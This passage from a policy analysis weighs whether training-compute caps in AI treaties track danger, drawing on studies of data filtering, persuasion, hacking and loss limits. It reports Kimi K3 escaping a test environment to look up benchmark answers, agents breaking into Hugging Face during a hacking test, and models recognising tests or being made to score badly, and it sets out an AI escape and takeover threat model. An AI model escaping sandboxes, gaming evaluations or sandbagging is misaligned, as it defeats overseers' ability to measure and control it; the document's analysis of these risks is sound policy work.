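O'Brien and colleagues tested directly whether hazardous knowledge can change while compute stays the same. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software first removed documents containing biological terms on a blocklist. The strongest filter removed a little over 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models repeated a small part of the remaining data so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

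The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on versions of the WMDP biology test from which the researchers had removed questions that models could guess. In one format, they scored no better than chance. They did about as well as the ordinary model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. All the models used the same amount of compute, so compute explains none of the difference in hazardous knowledge in this experiment.

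The effect of filtering was also fairly durable, as the filtered models still lagged the ordinary model after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That training takes only about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, so an attacker would probably find good data harder to get than compute. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt included it, as it might with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Their models were small and far behind the frontier, so the results may not fully apply to more capable ones.

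Moonshot provides a test at much larger scale. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks, but the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the cuts undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

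Filtering may work less well against hacking skill, because hacking draws on ordinary programming ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's finding that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot also traced the skill to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, so Maier's statement that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose is a little generous. K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and differs from it mainly in post-training. Moonshot published no compute figure for that post-training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement over K3 would have shown up in a FLOP count.

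Developers' data choices can cause a compute cap to err in two ways. Filtering the training data makes a large model less dangerous than its compute suggests, so the cap would forbid something relatively harmless. The worse error, for anyone who wants a cap, is allowing a small model that is more dangerous than its compute suggests, which can happen when a developer selects biological or security data. No rule about FLOP will induce a developer to filter its data.

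### Persuasion

Researchers have measured the effect of scale most carefully for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

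Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 1.59 points (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The trend was slightly steeper, at 1.83 points, among open models that the researchers had given identical post-training. The models' compute spans nearly five orders of magnitude, so the trend implies a substantial difference of about 7.6 points between the smallest and the largest.

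Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of scale among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The table gives their results for four of these models, with outside estimates of pretraining compute.

| Model | Estimated compute, FLOP | Change in opinion, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 |
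| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 |

The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than Grok 3, with about a twelfth of the compute. In a direct comparison, it also beat the older GPT-4o by 3.50 points, and the two differ only in post-training. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale alone.

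Prompting also affected how persuasive a model was. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence produced a change of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But the newer GPT-4o's claims were less accurate when it was told to use facts, at 62 per cent compared with 78 per cent otherwise.

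The strongest challenge to a training cap comes from a result with Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and would be allowed under the MIRI draft. Hackenburg and colleagues had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, the second model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a large model, so the experiment doesn't show what someone could do with small models alone.

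The trend suggests that capping training compute at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 would make chatbots about 3.2 points less persuasive, a little less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. A treaty meant to limit AI persuasion would do better to regulate post-training and use.

### Hacking

Hacking skill has risen along with general ability. By AISI's measures, the best models managed apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that need ten years of experience. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's earlier trends.

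AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag was longer on simulated multi-step attacks than on short tasks, but AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations.

Models with similar general ability can differ a lot in this one skill, though. An announcement of Kimi K3 on the Beijing government's website describes its overall intelligence as close to that of the world's leading closed models. In July 2026 the British institute tested K3 with CAISI, its American counterpart. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models:

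| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that give an attacker full control, out of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |

A gap of 0 to 20 is too large to explain away, even though the announcement is promotional and the institutes call their results preliminary. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, K3 learned a stronger model's general competence without its hardest skills, and the third link would be weaker for distilled models than for models trained from scratch.

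#### Can small models find the same flaws?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether cheap models could also find some of them. Fort's company, AISLE, sells security software that can run on many different models, so it has an interest in the answer. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty function, extracted from the code of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, the results ranged from a complete analysis to a confident statement that the code was safe. The models' ranking changed from task to task, and Fort concludes that hacking ability doesn't rise smoothly with size.

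Critics in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* point out that isolating the faulty function removes much of the work, and Fort agrees that his tests don't show open models finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish. He later ran six of the models on the corrected FreeBSD code. Only one recognised in every run that the flaw was gone, and three still reported the flaw every time.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, made the task harder by supplying whole files. They gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's test, when it saw only the faulty function, but missed it in all three attempts when it had nearly 3,000 lines to read. The comparison with Claude is less useful because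 the paper calls the model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of Opus 4, which is about a year older.

Small models did better in a larger study. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, collected 95 real flaws that AISLE's system had discovered and gave ten small or cheap models four attempts at each. The models were told which files to examine, usually about 900 lines in all, but not what was wrong. Each found between 38 and 65 of the flaws. The typical model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 per cent of those in C, the language of most operating systems. The study included no frontier model for comparison, and flaws that an AI system has already found may be easier than average for other AI models to find.

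Two of the ten models can be roughly compared by compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b found 52 flaws, and gpt-oss-20b, trained with about a ninth of the compute, found 40. Training the smaller model probably took between 3 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the MIRI cap. Mistral Small 4, which uses nearly twice as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-20b, found 38.

Fort argues that cheap models can make up for lower ability by scanning everything. That seems plausible for defenders, who can check many false alarms. The models in HoF-Bench were given only the faulty files, yet they still produced three or four reports for every flaw they correctly identified. The ratio would presumably be worse in a whole codebase, where most files contain no serious flaw. K3's results show that turning a flaw into a working attack is harder still. A cap on training compute would therefore probably hold back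 complete attacks more than the discovery of individual flaws, and only until developers learned to train better attackers within the cap.

### Access and safeguards

The harm a dangerous skill does also depends on who can use it. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' abilities. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this just by trying again. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether.

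Neither compute nor ability measures how strong a model's safeguards are. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' knowledge of hazardous biology with their responses to dangerous requests, and the two appear to be independent. Hooker notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private information they have memorised, but that both trends show up in models far below the legal thresholds. A popular model with a modest flaw of this kind could do more damage than a large model that few people use. Bommasani and colleagues therefore mention the number of users as another possible basis for a threshold.

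These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of harm, but they are weaker objections to using it in a treaty. Access and safeguards can change overnight if someone steals a model or its developer publishes it, so treaty drafters would rather limit what a model could do in the wrong hands.

### Does loss of control depend on general ability?

Treaty drafters can reply that most of the counterexamples are about misuse, while their main concern is an AI that escapes human control. The MIRI draft's exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology suggest that it isn't aimed at narrow systems. A model that proposes toxic molecules has no aims and can't act by itself. To escape control and stay free, an AI would presumably have to plan over long periods, break into computers, deceive people and obtain money and chips.

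If that is right, misuse can depend on a single skill, while escape requires several, and a model is limited by its weakest. An overall ability score is an unreliable guide to any one skill, but a better guide to whether a model has enough of all of them. Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits, for example, would probably hold it back in an escape, so its overall scores overstate the danger, which is a safer error for a cap than understating it.

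The reply answers the objection from the toxic-molecule study and most of the objection from the persuasion experiments, since a model that argues well about taxes may still be unable to run a data centre. It also explains why critics and drafters often have different risks in mind when they disagree. 10^24 FLOP may be a useful measure for someone worried about superintelligence, even though someone worried about biological weapons has good reason to think it the wrong one.

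But ability is only part of what makes loss of control likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that autonomy raises the risk, and that assessors must also look at a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. These propensities hardly follow general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its position in a popular chatbot ranking, so general ability accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in safety.

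Drafters can argue that if nobody can predict from a model's ability whether it will behave well, the cautious course is to limit the ability. That argument is reasonable, but drafters who make it give up the claim that compute tracks the risk of losing control. Compute can at most indicate which models would be capable of escaping if they tried.

Minor losses of control also happen well below superintelligence. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, even though it had not produced a single full exploit in the institutes' test a few weeks earlier. Escaping a poorly secured test is much easier than evading a determined government, so the episode is weak evidence about catastrophe. It does suggest that the ability an AI needs to escape control depends on how well people guard it, which no property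 of the model can determine.

The reply also doesn't answer the objection that better training methods, distillation and longer reasoning can raise general ability without more training FLOP. If loss of control depends on general ability, every such improvement matters more to the drafters than to people who worry mainly about misuse.

Narrow systems can also fall within the drafters' own concern. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to develop another. A model could do that if it were very good at programming and AI research and little else. Programming is also among the skills that reinforcement learning improves fastest. A model specialised in AI research and trained below the cap might pose no threat by itself but still give somebody the help they need to build a dangerous system.

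## How much error can a prohibition bear, compared with a duty to report?

Training compute predicts danger with a lot of error, and that error does more harm in a ban than in a duty to report. A compute threshold is like a medical screening test, which quickly picks out people who need a closer look but makes some mistakes. The threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it and raises false alarms about harmless models above it.

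### An invented example

Suppose developers plan 200 models, 10 of which would be dangerous, and a compute threshold catches 9 of the dangerous ones and 30 of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly favourable to the threshold, which catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and exempts 84 per cent of the harmless ones. Even so, only 9 of the 39 models it catches, or 23 per cent, are dangerous.

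The share is that low because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. In general, the share of caught models that are dangerous is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of all planned models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the threshold catches, and f is the share of harmless models that it catches. In the example, b is 0.05, s is 0.9 and f is about 0.16. If only one planned model in 200 were dangerous and the threshold were just as accurate, about 3 per cent of the models it caught would be dangerous.

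A cap would stop developers from building the 30 harmless models, while a reporting trigger would only require them to file a report and perhaps run some tests before carrying on.

Now suppose better training methods let developers build four of the nine dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. The regulator can accept the extra misses or lower the threshold enough to catch those four again. A lower threshold would also catch more harmless models, and the last column shows the result if it catches 50 more.

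| | Original threshold | After efficiency gains | After lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Harmless models caught, out of 190 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Share of caught models that are dangerous | 23% | 14% | 10% |

Developers of harmless models might also use the better methods to save compute. If the same proportion of harmless models as dangerous ones dropped below the threshold, about 23 per cent of the models above it would still be dangerous, but the threshold would miss half of the dangerous models.

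A reporting trigger allows a second test, which can correct many of the false alarms. Suppose the regulator tests the original 39 models, correctly identifying 8 of the 9 dangerous ones and clearing 27 of the 30 harmless ones. The regulator then restricts 11 models, of which 8, or 73 per cent, are dangerous. However, the second test adds one more miss, and it can't take place until the developer has at least partly trained the model.

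The regulator can also use the tests to judge whether the threshold is in the right place. Transformer suggested in 2024 setting the threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5, then raising it if tests of the larger models found nothing dangerous. A cap produces no such evidence, because nobody can test a model that developers were not allowed to train. A government could enforce a badly placed cap for years without finding out how many of the models it prevented would have been harmless.

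### When is a false alarm worth it?

Let V be the benefit of a harmless model and L the harm from a dangerous one. If a cap prevents every model above it, the original threshold in the example avoids harm of 9L and gives up benefits of 30V. The cap is better than no rule if L is more than 3.3 times V, or more than 6 times V after the efficiency gains. Lowering the threshold to catch the four dangerous models again is worthwhile only if L is more than 12.5 times V, since it also blocks another 50 harmless models.

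So a cap can be justified even when most of the models it stops are harmless, but it is harder to justify when the alternative is a reporting trigger. Suppose reporting and testing cost 1 per cent of V for each of the 39 models and prevent half of the harm from the dangerous ones. The cap then does better only if L is more than about 6.6 times V. If they prevent 90 per cent of the harm, L has to be more than about 33 times V.

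Much of the disagreement about caps is therefore about how much harm people can still prevent after someone has trained a dangerous model. Someone worried about ordinary hacking might think most of it is preventable, since providers can add safeguards and victims can repair their systems, while someone worried about superintelligence might think almost none of it is.

### How many models would a threshold catch?

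The example has 200 models because real counts are heading towards that size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives median projections of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If investment levels off, the forecast falls to about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads to more companies, it rises to about 80 and 528.

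Epoch AI counts only notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, very expensive, widely used, historically significant or among the best of their time. It also counts a base model and its post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single entry, though a law might count them separately. These choices matter most for a low threshold. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

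Epoch AI's search, which ran to about the middle of 2025, identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 would have covered between 33 models and the 324 or more above 10^23. Three of the 33 models generate video. The search found no biology models above 10^25, so a cap at that level would not have blocked any known biology model.

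As far as anyone knows, none of those 33 models has caused a catastrophe. If the threshold was meant to detect models that do, it has produced 33 false alarms and no correct detections. Supporters of a cap can fairly reply that it has to work before the first catastrophe. But with no known examples of catastrophically dangerous models, nobody can measure what share of them a given cap would catch, so there is no measured figure to replace the 90 per cent in the invented example.

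The proposed thresholds differ about as much as one would expect given this ignorance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a number. Their bans begin at 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP. Andrea Miotti is the first author of one of the two proposals at 10^27, but he and Akash Wasil suggested 10^21 in an earlier treaty proposal, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). That review also lists suggestions of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 from other groups.

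Three of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also require a licence or monitoring for training above a lower threshold, set at a hundredth of the compute at which the ban starts. In a false alarm between the two thresholds, the developer loses time, money and privacy, but not necessarily the model.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models. He added that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He presumably meant the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic now recommends 10^25 as the trigger for regulation. Lowering a reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add some paperwork, but lowering a cap by the same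 factor would forbid every model between the two.

#### Errors in the count itself

Outsiders can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold by misjudging its compute. Only 9 of the 33 estimates in Epoch AI's list have its highest confidence rating. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, while Hackenburg and colleagues used an estimate of 2.1 × 10^26 for their persuasion study, which is above it.

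When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24.

An inspector with access to the training code could estimate compute much more accurately. But a government that suspected a rival of breaking a treaty might have only the finished model's performance as evidence. With errors of this size, it could wrongly accuse a country of exceeding a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Under a reporting rule, such a mistake leads to a request for documents, but Scher and colleagues would let governments respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, with stronger measures to disrupt the project.

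### The case for a low cap

Supporters of a low cap argue that if it turns out to be too strict, officials can raise it and developers can train their models later. With a looser cap, somebody may train, copy or lose control of a dangerous model before officials tighten it, and the government may be unable to undo that.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and sorts them by how easily governments could undo them. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing such a model, and releasing one that can run and copy itself without human help. Political obstacles, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections, are mostly easier to reverse. He argues that there will be no clear sign when a point of no return is near, so governments that wait for a sign may act too late.

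Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around a 10 per cent chance that AI advances will cause human extinction, and argue that governments would not accept such a risk from any other technology. If L includes extinction, it is vastly larger than V, and preventing one miss is worth almost any number of false alarms.

Each dangerous model that a cap misses also adds to the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe. If the cap misses all ten dangerous models in the example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65 per cent. If it misses five, as it does after the efficiency gains, the chance is 41 per cent, and if it misses one, the chance is 10 per cent. Catching half of the dangerous models therefore removes much less than half of the risk, which is a good reason to set the cap well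 below the level at which anyone expects danger.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin for a related reason, which is that the ability tests guiding their cap are imprecise.

This reasoning supports a low cap but does not determine how low. If false alarms count for almost nothing, it supports a cap of 10^22 more strongly than one of 10^24, and a ban on all training more strongly still. Scher and colleagues at MIRI stop well short of a total ban. They describe their plan as a balance between effectiveness and what is politically possible, and admit that the balance may not be the best one.

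### What a low cap gives up

Some false alarms also do irreversible harm. If a cap delays a drug by ten years, lifting the cap won't help the patients who died waiting for it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial abilities among the downsides of their plan, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's lead in AI.

Their draft's exceptions for narrow systems and people's continued use of existing models should limit these losses a good deal, but neither can provide the benefits that only a more capable general model would bring. Exceptions also require officials to judge whether a large model is safe before anyone has trained it, which the drafters doubt anyone can do reliably. In the invented example, officials who exempted ten harmless models would reduce the false alarms from 30 to 20. If they also exempted one dangerous model by mistake, the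 misses would rise from one to two.

The more benefits a cap blocks, the more a country or company gains by leaving the treaty or cheating. Barnett expects economic and military pressure to push states towards more advanced systems, and notes that states might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming. He also thinks medical and scientific breakthroughs, or the promise of them, could turn the public against restraint. If people blame the cap for the lack of a treatment, governments will find it hard to keep.

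If one country defected, everyone could lose much of the benefit of a cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A cap that loses its signatories' support can therefore impose the burdens of false alarms while leaving most of the danger of misses.

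A cap has to fall as training methods improve, so a low one also covers ordinary computers sooner. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Their draft restricts research to keep the cap from having to fall that far, but these restrictions prevent useful discoveries as well as dangerous ones, which adds more false alarms.

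### What happens when a cap ends

An overhang is unused potential that builds up while a rule holds development back. Under a training cap, companies can keep building chips to serve users, and researchers may keep finding better methods unless the treaty stops them. If the cap ends suddenly, developers can use all of these chips and methods at once.

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts five years. At the start, the largest company has enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and this capacity doubles every year. When the cap ends, the company can train with 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,200 times as much as in its last lawful run. At the average slope for the Llama families, that would add about 1.3 points on Ho and colleagues' ability scale. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4 on that scale, and that gain took nearly two and a half years, while the jump after the cap could take one training run of a few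 months. The size of the jump is a long extrapolation, but its direction is hard to dispute.

Developers could already use many of the better methods in the last lawful run, which limits how much those methods add to the jump. The exceptions are methods that help mainly in large runs. Researchers might have thought of several of these during the five years but been unable to use them fully until the cap ended.

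An overhang makes progress more abrupt, but it doesn't make AI more advanced than it would have been without a cap, since developers would presumably have reached the same ability earlier. Governments and other institutions would have less time to notice problems in one generation of models before the next arrived, and several rival developers might make the same jump in ability together.

A treaty could reduce the overhang by limiting chip production or by raising the cap in steps when the treaty ends. In the example, tenfold increases would spread the jump over four steps. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and perhaps after setting up an AI project under worldwide monitoring. This approach makes sense for a planned ending but gives no protection if the treaty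 collapses.

The drafters discuss the same danger from a single country that breaks out of the treaty. With chips already in place, that country might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters would still keep the chips so that people can go on using current models, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to prevent a breakout. Keeping the chips makes the cap less disruptive, but it also makes a failure of the cap more dangerous.

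Supporters can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. Dean and Larsen propose moving companies' computing away from research on new abilities and towards safety work and serving customers. They roughly estimate that one version, starting in January 2027, would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but governments could use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues similarly say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

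The reply is convincing if inspectors use the time to learn to monitor data centres and researchers use it to learn to detect deceptive models. A year of that work is very valuable. But if rivals spend the year stockpiling chips and waiting for the treaty to fail, everyone may end up worse off.

### From a filter to a ban

It is possible to support compute as a first filter and still oppose it as the basis for a ban, as Heim and Koessler do. A filter only has to be easy to apply and point regulators towards a group of models that is riskier than average.

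A ban is justified only if some models within developers' reach are so dangerous that stopping them outweighs the loss of many harmless ones. It also requires evidence that tests and safeguards would come too late or fail, because otherwise a reporting requirement combined with tests would prevent most of the harm while blocking far fewer harmless models. People who believe that superintelligence is close and that nobody could control it will accept both premises, but people who worry mainly about hacking or persuasion have much less reason to.

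The ban must also work as a barrier, however bad the danger is. Models below the cap have to stay safe for as long as the treaty is needed, even after further training, distillation or heavy use. A filter can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models, but one miss could defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. Enough countries have to comply that the forbidden model isn't built elsewhere, and if the treaty ends, it has to end without a sudden jump that cancels the benefit of the delay.

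Even a very large possible catastrophe can't justify the cap if these practical premises fail. If developers can build a model with the dangerous ability while staying below the cap, or a rival can build one in secret, the cap blocks harmless models and the catastrophe can still happen.

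## What could be measured instead of training compute, or alongside it?

Most ways around a compute cap exist because FLOP only indirectly measure what a model can do. A more direct measure would close some of these loopholes. But compute suits a treaty because developers know the figure before they train, a rival government can check it without seeing the model, and it is hard to fake. A substitute has to do well on those points and also track danger more closely, and nobody has yet proposed one that beats compute on all of them.

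### A limit on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and stay within each limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the use of software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

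He expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. At that level, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half, compared with about 0.40 for GPT-4o, whose loss was 0.904. Loss would fall through that range in under seven weeks at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's models since February 2026, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. Companies would have to agree on a limit quickly for it to make any difference.

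The main attraction of a loss limit, such as 0.70, is that officials can leave it unchanged as training methods improve, whereas they have to keep lowering a compute cap. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A developer can also forecast the loss before a training run, measure it on every saved version of the model, and stop the run at the limit.

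Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies that use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and an unadjusted limit of 0.80 would stop only the second. Dividing by characters gives 0.225 for both. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. The arithmetic is easy, but the companies would still need to use the same test text.

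#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed shared measures but rejected loss as the sole basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. On the published figures, a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores higher on Anthropic's capability index. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, so loss would work well as a reporting trigger. But a cap requires assurance that permitted models are weak, which a high loss can't provide.

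Kaplan also thinks developers could evade a loss limit with almost no downside, by training in ways that raise the measured loss without making the model less capable. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, shares this worry. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately crude example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable.

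Auditors would notice that. A company might more subtly train the model to give a probability of one in a million to some unimportant kind of token that makes up 1 per cent of the test text. Each such token would have a loss of 13.8, raising the average by about 0.13, or roughly ten months of OpenAI's progress at the recent rate. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit that some cases would be hard to judge. A company might have good reasons to start predicting several tokens at once or to switch tokenizers.

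Even without cheating, a model with a lower loss is not always more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that loss also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on each of 100 yes-or-no questions. It gets every question right and has a loss of 0.51. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent on 90 of the questions and 40 per cent on the other ten. It gets only 90 right, but its loss is 0.10.

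凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, describes his remaining objection, which is that he expects companies under the limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning. He considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that stray from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and it has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit would do some harm even where companies obeyed it. A second limit, on post-training, would reduce the problem, and the MIRI draft includes one for a different reason.

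Kaplan has a commercial interest, because a naive limit per token would stop Anthropic before OpenAI. But his argument that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning is still strong, because OpenAI's own figures support it. Pachocki had also listed progress outside pretraining as one of the difficulties with his own proposal.

#### Better than nothing?

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticism but still conclude that a loss limit would help, though less than other measures. They consider a simple version, in which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think the limit's omissions make it incomplete but are no reason to reject it, and that a first shared standard would give the companies something to improve. They also say a reasonable third party would need to judge compliance, and Pachocki does not name one.

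Larsen and colleagues' main worry about post-training is more serious than their verdict suggests. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could then probably build still more capable AIs despite the limit. Meanwhile, companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they couldn't use, but that a thief or a company leaving the agreement could exploit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on those methods as well. Their ranking is not neutral, because Larsen co-wrote the rival proposal they prefer, which limits how much compute goes to research.

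To verify a loss limit between states, inspectors would have to run the other country's most advanced model and read its training code, whereas they could count chip-hours without doing either. They would have to run the model on text its developer had never seen, because a developer who knew the text could deliberately make the model predict those passages badly.

### Tests of ability

Tests of a finished model measure its danger more directly than loss or compute does. They capture gains from distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, regardless of the FLOP count. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability index such as Epoch AI's could measure the first, and auditors inside the companies would check the results for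 models that outsiders can't use.

Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, so he chose measures to identify models that could escape notice and accelerate research. These measures would be of little use for assessing a protein-design tool or a persuasive chatbot. A government worried about biological weapons would need other tests, and would need to run them even on models with unremarkable overall scores.

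The obvious weakness of these measures is that the model already exists when the results come in. Kaplan pairs them with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait a set number of days before using a new model to develop stronger AI. The delay would leave time to test the model before it can contribute to its successor. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concern about self-improvement. A waiting period doesn't help if someone steals the model during it, which is the danger that led the treaty drafters to choose compute.

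A developer under a limit also has a reason to want its model to score badly. Giving the model fewer tokens may be enough, without any tampering. AISI's hacking tests showed that scores depend strongly on the token budget. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the tokens, tools and number of attempts, and somebody would have to update those terms as users found better ways to run models. Models may add to the problem, since Pachocki expects the next generation to recognise tests more often and current methods of auditing its aims to work less well.

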